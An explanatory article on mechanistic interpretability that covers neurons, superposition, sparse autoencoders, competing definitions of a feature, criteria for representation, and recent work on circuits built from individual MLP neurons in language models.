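# Features as the basic units of representation in neural networks

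## Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoders

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by computing long lists of numbers. Training determines how the network computes these numbers, and nobody labels them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks work, describe the lists in terms of features. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents (a curve in an image, text in Arabic, a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge) or the internal unit that represents it, though researchers dispute the exact meaning. They also disagree about whether these units are single neurons, directions across many neurons, or shapes of several dimensions, and some doubt that a network has one correct set of units.

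### Layers, neurons and activations

Networks consist of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and passes another list on to the next. A neuron, as Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, define it for simple networks, is a single unit that takes inputs from several other units and outputs one number. Typically it multiplies each incoming number by a weight of its own, adds up the products, and adds a constant, the bias. If the total is negative, the neuron outputs zero. In symbols:

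activation = ReLU(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights and b the bias. The dot product w·x multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, and ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights and bias stay fixed after training, while the activation, the number the neuron outputs, changes with each input. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of these numbers at a layer.

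In an image network, the input is a picture, stored as three colour values for each pixel. An early neuron takes input from a small patch, and the network applies the same weights at every position. If those weights are positive along an arc and negative on either side of it, the neuron has a high activation wherever the picture contains that curve. Later neurons take the activations of earlier ones as inputs, so their weights can pick out combinations of curves and textures, such as a wheel or a dog's snout.

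Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Such units are called polysemantic, while units that respond to a single thing are called monosemantic. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier studied in much early interpretability work, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and another from a small language model, where a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

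### Neurons in a transformer

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers, or vector, for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this list the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as a vector that represents the token alone. The network then passes it through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information from one token's stream to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's stream separately. Both read from the stream and add their results back into it, so the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added.

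The residual stream has no built-in axes. Rotating it, and rotating every weight matrix that touches it to match, would leave the network's behaviour exactly the same, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything alone. The hidden units of the MLP are different because the MLP applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU to each of them separately, so a rotation would change the result. Some papers call a coordinate of the residual stream a neuron, but the word more commonly refers only to the hidden units of the MLP, as in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026).

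A transformer neuron has an input side and an output side. On the output side, as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, put it, the neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Only the amount varies from input to input. On the input side, older transformers took a single dot product with the stream and applied a function like ReLU to it. Many recent ones, including the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, use gated neurons, which take two dot products. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, write the contribution of a gated neuron as

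Swish(w_gate·x) × (w_in·x) × w_out

where x is now the residual stream, w_gate·x is the gate reading, w_in·x is the input reading and w_out is the fixed output vector. Swish(u) = u/(1 + e^(−u)) is a smooth relative of ReLU. It stays close to u when u is large and positive, and close to zero when u is very negative, but in between it dips slightly below zero. That dip gives a gated neuron four kinds of behaviour where a ReLU neuron has one:

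| Gate reading | Input reading | Swish of the gate | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.72 |
| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.72 |

A negative activation subtracts the output vector from the stream, so its effect is opposite to that of a positive one. Researchers sometimes study the two signs separately, as the neuron's positive and negative poles. Even one pole can cover two cases, since the activation is positive when the readings are both positive or both negative. Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector lines up with the word "again". When both readings were positive, they found no obvious pattern in the text. When both were negative, which happened 17% of the time, the strongest activations came where "again" was a likely next word, for instance after "once". A tool that recorded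 only the largest positive activations would have missed this pattern.

Each neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector, so an MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with the activations as weights. Elhage and colleagues estimate that an MLP typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer network, roughly 100 neurons per dimension have written to the stream, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another.

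### Activations as sums of directions

The idea of a weighted sum of fixed vectors extends to units other than neurons. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write a network's activation on an input x as

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Each a is a direction, a fixed vector in the space of activations, and each z is the strength of the matching feature on that input. Their example is the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". Its activation would be the sum of directions for tennis, Novak Djokovic, Rafael Nadal, a championship match, events in England, a decisive victory, and a few more. The features for algebraic geometry and cats would have strength zero. M, the total number of features, may be enormous, but only a small number have non-zero strength on any one input, so researchers call the sum sparse.

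The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features appear in a network's activations as certain lengths along certain directions. "Linear" describes only this final representation. The network may need a great deal of nonlinear computation to determine from pixels or words that a text is about tennis, and the hypothesis doesn't cover how it does so. A single neuron is a special case, since its activation is the coordinate along one axis of the MLP's hidden layer, and an axis is a direction.

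Reading a feature back is simplest when the directions are at right angles to each other. If each direction also has length 1, the dot product of the activation with a₁ is exactly z₁, because the dot product of a₁ with itself is 1 and with every other direction is 0. But a space of d dimensions can have at most d directions at right angles to each other, and d is in the thousands in large models. If a language model represents more than d properties, their directions can't all be at right angles.

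### Superposition

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are not quite at right angles. The smallest geometric example represents three features in a plane by vectors of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other: a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−½, √3/2) and a₃ = (−½, −√3/2). The dot product of any two different vectors is −½. Suppose each feature has strength 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, and its reading is the dot product of the activation with its vector, with negative values set to zero.

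| Features on | Activation | Three readings | After the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | a₁ + a₂ | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is on, it is recovered exactly, even though three features share two dimensions. The overlap between directions, or interference, produces only negative readings, which the cut removes. When two are on, the readings still pick out the right pair, but at half strength. When all three are on, the vectors cancel. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that no method of reading can distinguish this case from the one where no feature is on.

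Whether this arrangement helps depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is on with probability p, independently of the others. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and ignore the third, which produces a squared error of 1 whenever the third is on, or p on average. The triangle's squared error is ½ when exactly two features are on and 3 when all three are, or 1.5p² + 1.5p³ on average. At p = 0.01 the triangle's error is about 66 times smaller, because for small p it shrinks roughly as p², while the alternative's shrinks only as p. The two errors are equal near p = 0.46, and above that the triangle does worse.

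In a large network, the overlaps are much smaller in magnitude than −½. Two random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space typically have a dot product of about ±0.016. If 50 other features are active at strength 1, their overlaps add an error of about 0.11 to the reading of any one feature, which is tolerable. If 100,000 were active, the error would be about 5, which is too large to detect a true reading of 1.

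None of this shows that training would ever produce such an arrangement. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested that with networks small enough to inspect completely. They made up lists of features, each of them zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A network had to squeeze each list into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it:

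h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, and the model uses the same directions to read the features back. The training loss was the squared error, with some features weighted more heavily than others. A linear version without the ReLU served as a comparison.

With 20 features and 5 dimensions, the linear network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU network did the same when the features were always on. As they became rarer, it began to store extra features at overlapping angles, starting with the less important ones. Two features often shared a dimension, one pointing in the positive direction and the other in the negative direction. The ReLU allows this overlap because it sets negative values to zero, so negative interference causes no error when only one feature is on. A slightly negative bias can also remove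 small positive interference.

In a separate experiment with two features and one dimension, the experimenters varied a feature's rarity and importance, and the best solution switched abruptly between ignoring the feature, giving it the whole dimension and storing the pair as opposites. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the features formed regular figures: opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Each feature in a triangle gets two thirds of a dimension, and each feature in an opposite pair gets half. Elhage and colleagues also found that small networks could compute at least one simple function, the absolute value, on features in superposition.

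These experiments show that gradient descent can find superposition when features are sparse and the network has fewer dimensions than features, but not how much superposition a language model contains. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which results would carry over to real networks, and suspected that the tidy geometry was partly an artefact of their set-up. Researchers also disagree about where in a transformer to expect superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons.

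Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since a neuron whose axis is partly aligned with many feature directions responds a little to each of those features. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features whose directions are perpendicular, each aligned with one neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron polysemantic, because it now responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other.

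### Sparse autoencoders

In the toy models, the experimenters knew the features because they had defined them. In a trained language model, researchers have only the activations and don't know the features' directions or strengths.

Even when the directions are known, the strengths are ambiguous. In the triangle, the three vectors sum to zero, so the activation a₁ also equals 2a₁ + a₂ + a₃, 3a₁ + 2a₂ + 2a₃, and so on. The first combination, a₁ alone, is the shortest, and a search for the smallest total strength finds it. The same search gets the two-feature case right: for a₁ + a₂ it returns strengths of 1 and 1, where the simple cut gave ½ and ½. Sparsity therefore makes the problem solvable, although the full search takes a lot of computation.

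The number of dimensions a network needs also depends on how its features are read. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) compares plain dot products with a sparse search when any k features may be on together and the reading must be accurate for every such combination. The number of dimensions has to grow almost as k² with dot products, but only roughly as k with a sparse search. Adding a bias and a nonlinear cutoff to the dot products does not help much. This result is less encouraging than the toy models suggest, but those models had to do well only on average.

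A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, approximates the search with less computation and learns the directions at the same time. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the stored activations of the first. Bricken and colleagues' version works as follows.

1. Run the language model on a large body of text and record the activation vector x at one chosen place, such as the hidden layer of an MLP.
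2. In the encoder, subtract a fixed offset from x and take its dot product with a separate list of weights for each unit of the autoencoder, then add that unit's bias. The autoencoder usually has many more units than x has numbers.
3. Cut negative results to zero with a ReLU. What remains are the strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, most of them zero.
4. In the decoder, multiply each strength by a direction that belongs to that unit, add up the results and restore the offset. The sum, x̂, is the reconstruction of x.
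5. Compute the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …), and adjust all the weights, biases and directions a little to reduce it. Repeat over the whole set of activations.

The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the units, and so favours reconstructions that use few of them. The number λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The penalty also lowers the strengths of units that ought to be on. A common alternative drops the penalty and replaces the ReLU cut in step 3 with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest results for each input and sets the others to zero. The researcher then chooses the degree of sparsity directly.

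After training, the decoder directions form the dictionary. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that many researchers call the learned units latents, because "feature" already has several different meanings. The separate word is useful because training does not guarantee that a latent captures a feature of the language model. To interpret a latent, researchers look at the texts on which its strength is highest and at how changing that strength affects the model's output.

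Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and studied one with 4,096 most closely. Some latents stopped activating during training, so the researchers periodically reset them to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. They had tried more powerful algorithms for finding sparse features, but chose the autoencoder partly because it is weaker. A stronger algorithm might find features that the language model itself cannot access, whereas an autoencoder, with one layer of dot products and a ReLU, is about as powerful as the MLP.

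Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumptions of the linear picture: a feature is a single fixed direction, strengths add, and few features are on at a time. They also rely on the assumption that the sparsest description is the one that makes most sense to people. The loss does not depend on what the language model goes on to do with the activation, so a latent can improve the reconstruction without matching anything the model uses. The researcher fixes the size of the dictionary in advance, and the choice of training text affects which latents appear. Sharkey and colleagues cite one case where autoencoders trained on general text lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations had them.

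Sparse autoencoders also never reconstruct activations perfectly, and the error can considerably worsen the model's predictions. According to Sharkey and colleagues, when researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Some of the error may be noise, but much of it can be predicted from the original activation by a linear formula, so the autoencoder missed some of the activation's structure.

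## What researchers mean by a feature

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did much to establish the term "feature" in *Zoom In*. They studied InceptionV1 and claimed that "features are the fundamental unit of neural networks", adding that features correspond to directions and are often single neurons. They called the claim speculative and compared it to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, two of which biologists still accept and one of which was badly wrong. Researchers still use similar wording, as when Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) describe features as "the fundamental units of representation" in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*.

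In their glossary, Olah and colleagues define a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning any function that assigns one number to each input. A meaningful feature genuinely responds to a property people can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Their substantive claim is therefore that the directions in a trained network are typically meaningful, which other researchers doubted. Some thought image networks responded mostly to textures and local patterns, and that researchers had misread the neurons that seemed to detect objects. Such a mistake is possible because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs respond to many of the same photographs.

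### Three candidate definitions

Two years later, Elhage and colleagues found no definition of a feature that they were confident about, and considered three.

Defining a feature as any function of the input, which is close to the glossary entry in *Zoom In*, is too broad. If a network represents cats with strength z₁ and cars with strength z₂, then z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ are also functions of the input. They carry the same information as the original pair, since half their total is z₁ and half their difference is z₂. Yet Elhage and colleagues regarded cat and car as features and "cat plus car" as a mixture of features. They thought real features were basic abstractions that form reliably across models, which the definition doesn't require.

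A narrower definition would count only properties that people understand. Elhage and colleagues objected that a network may use a property nobody understands yet. If AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, discovered an important chemical structure, people might not recognise it at first. In a milder case, some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other. This initially confused Olah and colleagues, who later concluded that the neurons help to find the edges of objects against a blurred background. The neurons' behaviour did not change when the researchers understood it, so it would be odd to say that the neurons only began to detect a feature at that point.

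Elhage and colleagues preferred a third definition, in which a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network will reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they appear in every reasonably capable vision model that researchers have examined closely. For the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, the hope is that a larger network would have a separate neuron for each. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular. It doesn't specify how large the network must be, and the natural test, checking whether each feature has its own neuron, assumes that we already know what the features are.

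Bricken and colleagues found a further difficulty when they tried to train models without superposition, in some cases by allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. The models still had polysemantic neurons. To explain this, they give an example in which four equally common features, A to D, each call for a different next token, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct token.

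- If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A's token with certainty and divides its probability equally among the other three tokens the rest of the time. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always divides its probability between two tokens. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. This doesn't refute the third definition, because a network with four neurons could have one for each feature, but it means the definition depends on an untested prediction about larger networks.

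### Properties of the input and units of the network

All three definitions use "feature" for a property or function of the input, not for the internal unit that represents it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) separates the two senses using a standard distinction from philosophy between content and vehicle. The content of a representation is what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The vehicle is the internal state that represents it, such as a neuron's activation or a direction.

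*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a 2024 LessWrong post, illustrates the distinction between content and vehicle with a classifier that distinguishes animals from inanimate objects. Whether the classifier detects fur, scales or feathers is a question about content, while where in the network it processes information about fur is a question about vehicles. Contents and vehicles need not match one to one, since several vehicles may share a content and a polysemantic neuron may be a single vehicle with more than one content.

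Even researchers who use "feature" only for vehicles of representation mean different things by it. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) identifies four uses in mechanistic interpretability: individual neurons, linear directions, the dictionary elements that a sparse autoencoder learns, and the nodes of a circuit, which is a connected part of the network that produces some behaviour. Researchers can intervene on all four. The paper itself defines a feature as any subspace of the network's representation, so a feature can have several dimensions, and it treats the feature's meaning as a separate empirical question. This definition avoids both the circularity and the dependence on human understanding. But it is as permissive as "any function of the input", since a subspace that mixes cats and cars also qualifies, so researchers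 need evidence to pick out the interesting features.

### Evidence from images and from text

For images, Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 detects curves. Each neuron responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together the family covers all orientations. Four of the arguments concern the images that excite the neurons:

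- Among ordinary photographs, those with the highest activations contain curves in the expected orientation.
- When researchers start with an image and adjust its pixels to raise a neuron's activation, they reliably get curves.
- Artificially drawn curves excite the neurons near the expected orientation, while straight lines and sharp corners do not excite them strongly.
- As researchers rotate a photograph, one neuron's activation gradually falls and that of the neuron for the next orientation rises.

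The photographs show what excites a neuron in practice, but their contents are correlated. For example, a picture with a dog's head usually has fur in it too. The synthesised images help because everything in them is there to raise the activation.

The other three arguments concern the neuron's wiring. Its weights are positive for earlier curve detectors that lie along the arc at matching angles, and negative for those at opposing angles. Neurons in later layers use its activation to detect circles, spirals and other curved shapes. Olah and colleagues also set a curve detector's weights by hand, based on their understanding of the algorithm, and it behaved much like the original. They concluded that curves cause these neurons to fire, but could not fully rule out a rare second cause.

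To study a unit in a language model, researchers can look at passages with the unit's activation marked on each token, much as they look at sets of photographs for a vision model. Synthesising inputs is harder for language models because a token can only be replaced by another token, not adjusted slightly like a pixel's brightness. But a language model's output is easier to interpret than an intermediate layer of a vision network. Before computing probabilities, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Researchers can estimate how much a unit raises or lowers each logit by multiplying the unit's direction by the weights that lead to the logits. These estimates, called logit weights, describe nearly all of the unit's effect in a one-layer model, but in a deeper model they leave out whatever later layers do with the unit's output.

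### Features described by their effects

A unit's logit weights are sometimes the best description of it. Elhage and colleagues' examples of features include "action" neurons, which help to produce particular words. The OLMo-7B neuron whose output vector lines up with "again" is similar. That word can follow "once", "never" or "try" in passages on any subject, so the passages that trigger such a neuron may seem unrelated even though its effect is simple to state.

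A language model uses what it has computed about a passage to score possible next tokens, and very different passages can have the same likely next token. Units near the input may therefore group passages by what they contain, while units near the output may group them by what comes next. This complicates the idea of polysemanticity, because a neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated inputs may have a single effect on the output.

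Philosophers make a related distinction between states that should fit the world, as beliefs do, and states that the world should come to fit, as desires do. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) suggests that this distinction may extend to simple internal states, but gives an account only of the first kind. An "again" neuron seems closer to the second kind, because it would be strange to call it mistaken whenever the next word turned out to be something else, though one could also describe it as predicting "again".

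### The Arabic-script feature

For some features, the triggers and the effects match. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent in their one-layer transformer that responds to text in Arabic script, including Farsi and Urdu. They wanted to show that it is active on most such text and almost no other text, and that it affects the model's output accordingly.

They first needed a measure of Arabic script that did not depend on the latent. Since the script uses known blocks of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, they could estimate

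score = log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

for a piece of text s. The score is high when s is much more likely in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole.

Specificity is the share of the latent's activity that falls on Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, a share about 620 times as large. Specificity is 25% when the latent is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5. Bricken and colleagues give most weight to the strong activations, because in a one-layer model a latent's effect on the logits is roughly proportional to its activation.

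The result is weaker for sensitivity, the share of Arabic-script text on which the latent is active. In a sample of passages, the latent was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the", and a second latent was active at exactly those places. The model also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. The main latent is typically active only on the second token, while a third latent is active on the first. Across 40 million tokens, the main latent's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the script measure, which reflects both specificity and sensitivity.

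To test the downstream effect, Bricken and colleagues began with the logit weights. Most were near zero, but a small separate group, corresponding to Arabic characters and tokens that form parts of them, was strongly positive. They then ablated the latent by running the model as far as the MLP, subtracting the latent's contribution, and letting the model finish. This made the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens. The only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that other scripts also use. Finally, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, held the latent at its highest observed value, and sampled continuations, which supported the same interpretation. The autoencoder's training took no account of the model's output, so it did not build in these effects.

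No single neuron responds to Arabic script the way the latent does. Bricken and colleagues examined the 20 passages that activated each neuron most strongly, and found Arabic script in only one passage, for one neuron. The latent's direction has coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity matches the latent's most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers also trained a second transformer from a different random start and found a latent in it whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first latent.

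This is strong evidence that the latent tracks Arabic script and affects the output as expected, but weaker evidence that the network has one unit for Arabic script, since several latents each cover part of it. Bricken and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose examples that were easy to test. Unicode defines exactly which characters belong to a script, but nothing similar exists for a topic such as fantasy games.

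### Information decoded and information used

Specificity and sensitivity are correlations, and correlation with a property is a weak standard for representation. In the weakest sense that *Use and usability* (2026) describes, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement or anxiety. Activity in a network's hidden layers likewise represents the input, whatever the network does with it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) treats carrying information as insufficient for representation, because tree rings carry information about a tree's age but no system needs to use it.

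The usual measure of shared information is mutual information,

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If an activation makes a property of the input even slightly easier to guess, the value is above zero. Researchers often look for such information with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict a property from the activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of information in activations, including syntactic categories and sentence length.

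A successful probe shows that a layer contains the information the probe was trained to predict, but the network may not use it. Suppose a hidden layer holds two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the output depends only on h₁. A probe can read h₂ perfectly, but changing h₂ has no effect on the output.

Masip and colleagues describe how a network that learns a second task and forgets the first could end up with a feature that a probe can find but a later layer can no longer read. Suppose the network represents "yellow" along (1, 0), and a later layer reads the feature by taking the dot product with (1, 0), which gives 1 when yellow has strength 1. If further training turns the feature's vector to (0, 1) but leaves the later layer's weights unchanged, the dot product falls to 0. A new probe could still find yellow without error, as long as no other feature overlaps with it.

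Joshi and colleagues use refusal, a chat model's declining to answer a request, to show how much each kind of evidence supports.

| Question | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Do certain activations go with refusal? | A probe predicts refusal from one layer | Refusal is decodable from that layer |
| Does changing the activations change refusal? | The model refuses more or less often after an intervention | The intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions |
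| Would another activation have caused refusal of this prompt? | A comparison for one prompt, with everything else held fixed | The change would have caused refusal on that run |

A common cause could explain the first row, since an earlier layer might represent something else that influences both the activations and the refusal. Even the second row doesn't show that researchers have found the network's only mechanism for refusal, because another part of the network might produce the same effect. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes". They also note that automated scores for how well a description fits a latent can be high even on random structure.

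### Criteria for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on philosophy to propose a stricter standard. An activation represents a property only if it meets three criteria:

1. Information: the activation carries information about the property.
2. Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: it is possible for the activation to represent the property wrongly.

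The second criterion rules out the unused h₂. Harding applies the criteria to researchers' methods as well as to networks. According to Williams and colleagues, she argues that iterative null space projection, a method for removing a property from activations, cannot show whether an activation represents the property under study or another property confounded with it.

Yetman's example of a map of Toronto helps clarify what counts as using information. The map carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Someone who navigates with it uses only the information about streets, so for that person the map does not represent the ink. Soaking up spilled milk with the map would not count as using the information about streets, because their layout would make no difference. The same reasoning applies to ablation. If removing a unit makes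 all of a model's predictions somewhat worse, the unit matters, but the result does not show what it represents. Removing the Arabic-script latent harmed predictions of Arabic script in particular, which is much better evidence of what that latent represents.

The criterion of possible error is less intuitive. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) illustrates it with a network that decides whether two inputs are the same. Suppose the network almost always follows the right procedure, but one pair of different inputs puts it in the internal state it normally has for matching pairs, and it gives the wrong label. It is natural to say that the network misrepresents the two inputs as the same, which helps explain the wrong answer.

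If a unit could not make errors, it would represent everything that activates it. For example, the Arabic-script latent is sometimes weakly active on other text. Those activations are errors if the latent represents Arabic script, but not if it represents "Arabic script or any of these other things". Similarly, one could say that the neuron for cats and cars represents cats and mistakes cars for them. Olah and colleagues' synthesised images count against that reading, because they contain cats' eyes and whiskers and, separately, the shiny fronts of cars, with no subtle resemblance between them.

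Not every account includes this criterion. Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for representation, none of which concerns error: the state carries information about the property, the system can use that information, using it enables behaviour that holds up under small changes in circumstances, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman also does not make success a requirement for representation, because a person who always holds the map upside down still has a map and gets lost in a consistent way.

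### What "fundamental" could mean

Harding's criteria can establish that an activation represents something, but not that the thing represented is a basic unit. Calling features basic units could mean that they are indivisible, that none is redundant, or that the network uses them.

A feature can be indivisible only relative to a particular layer. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 builds its dog-head detector from detectors for eyes, snouts and fur in earlier layers, and that it handles heads facing left and right separately before combining them. This doesn't show whether the feature has parts within its own layer, which requires separate tests. Their comparison of features to cells doesn't require features to be indivisible, since cells are basic units of living things and contain smaller parts.

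A feature is redundant if the others already determine its strength. Elhage and colleagues mention a well-known result in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", comes out near "queen". If a list of features already contains royalty and femaleness, "queen" may be redundant. Redundancy has to be judged by strengths rather than directions, because features can vary independently even when their directions are related. For example, if three features point from the center of an equilateral triangle to its corners, each direction is exactly minus the sum of the other two, but the strength of each feature can still change independently.

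Defining features by whether the network uses them gives yet another answer. A later layer might respond specifically to queens, and the network would then be using a feature that is both divisible and redundant. A list of indivisible and non-redundant directions might also include some that have no effect on the output. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention, and they question the assumption that one decomposition must be correct. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks are made of features or features are only a convenient description, but they regard the similar latents in their two transformers as a sign that features have some existence beyond a single model.

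## The view that individual neurons are the units

Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In 2025 and 2026, several groups re-examined the MLP neurons of modern language models and found them easier to interpret than many had assumed. These researchers argue that neurons are parts of the network itself, whereas a sparse autoencoder's latents belong to a second network that only approximates the first. They also think most neurons are clear enough to study directly.

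### The argument from architecture

Unlike rotating the residual stream, rotating an MLP's hidden layer changes a network's behaviour. Suppose a hidden layer has two neurons whose totals before ReLU are 1 and −1. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if the totals are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately and the rotation changed the coordinates.

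Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as one in which the architecture encourages features to line up with the axes. ReLU could provide this encouragement. Suppose one neuron's total is s, the strength of "cat", and another's is t, the strength of "car". ReLU can then cut off weak evidence for a cat without affecting the evidence for a car. Now suppose the network spreads both features over both neurons, making the totals (s + t)/√2 and (s − t)/√2. Whenever t is larger than s, ReLU sets the second total to zero, so later layers receive only (s + t)/√2. They could not distinguish a faint cat beside a car (s = 1, t = 2) from a very clear car alone (s = 0, t = 3).

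The architecture encourages features to align with individual neurons but does not guarantee it. In Bricken and colleagues' example with four features and one neuron, training favoured a neuron that responded to more than one feature. Neurons are a natural place to look for features, but researchers still have to check what the neurons do.

Linsefors gives further reasons to expect less superposition among MLP neurons than in the residual stream, at least in well-trained networks that are close to full capacity. She argues that the need for compression is much greater in the stream, and that superposition in both places would produce so much interference that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also cites results from VPD, a method that breaks a network's weights into separate parts, which finds fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.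 If the MLPs held many more features than neurons, one might expect it to find more active parts than neurons.

### Circuits made of neurons

If the neuron axes are special, researchers should need fewer neurons than residual stream coordinates to account for a behaviour. Arora and colleagues tested this. They noticed that earlier work had often compared latents with the coordinates of an MLP's output, the vector that the MLP adds to the stream. That vector already mixes the neurons' activations together, so its axes have no special role and the comparison was unfair to neurons in the usual sense.

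Their main task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The parents" the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" the reverse. Harder sentences put a distracting noun in between, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 others to test it. They scored every unit by its estimated effect on the verb, kept the units with the highest scores, and held all the others at their average activations. Then they calculated

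faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m is the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. The subscripts stand for the circuit alone, the model with every candidate unit held at its average, and the full model. If the three values were 4.6, 1 and 5, for example, faithfulness would be 0.9. The researchers also ran the test in reverse, averaging the units in the circuit and leaving the rest alone. A complete circuit should bring the same ratio close to 0, since otherwise other units could do the job without it.

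They first scored the units with integrated gradients, which moves a unit's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the paired sentence and adds up the effects. With this method, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, as expected from the argument from architecture. The neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents.

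A different scoring method, RelP, closed that gap. RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the network as constant multipliers for a given sentence. In Swish, for example, it fixes the factor 1/(1 + e^(−u)), so the function multiplies its input u by a constant. This makes the whole network linear, so a single calculation gives each unit's contribution. With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. The researchers used RelP only to choose the neurons and ran the tests on the original model. Neurons also did well when the search for circuits did not use paired sentences, and results from two Gemma 2 models gave further support.

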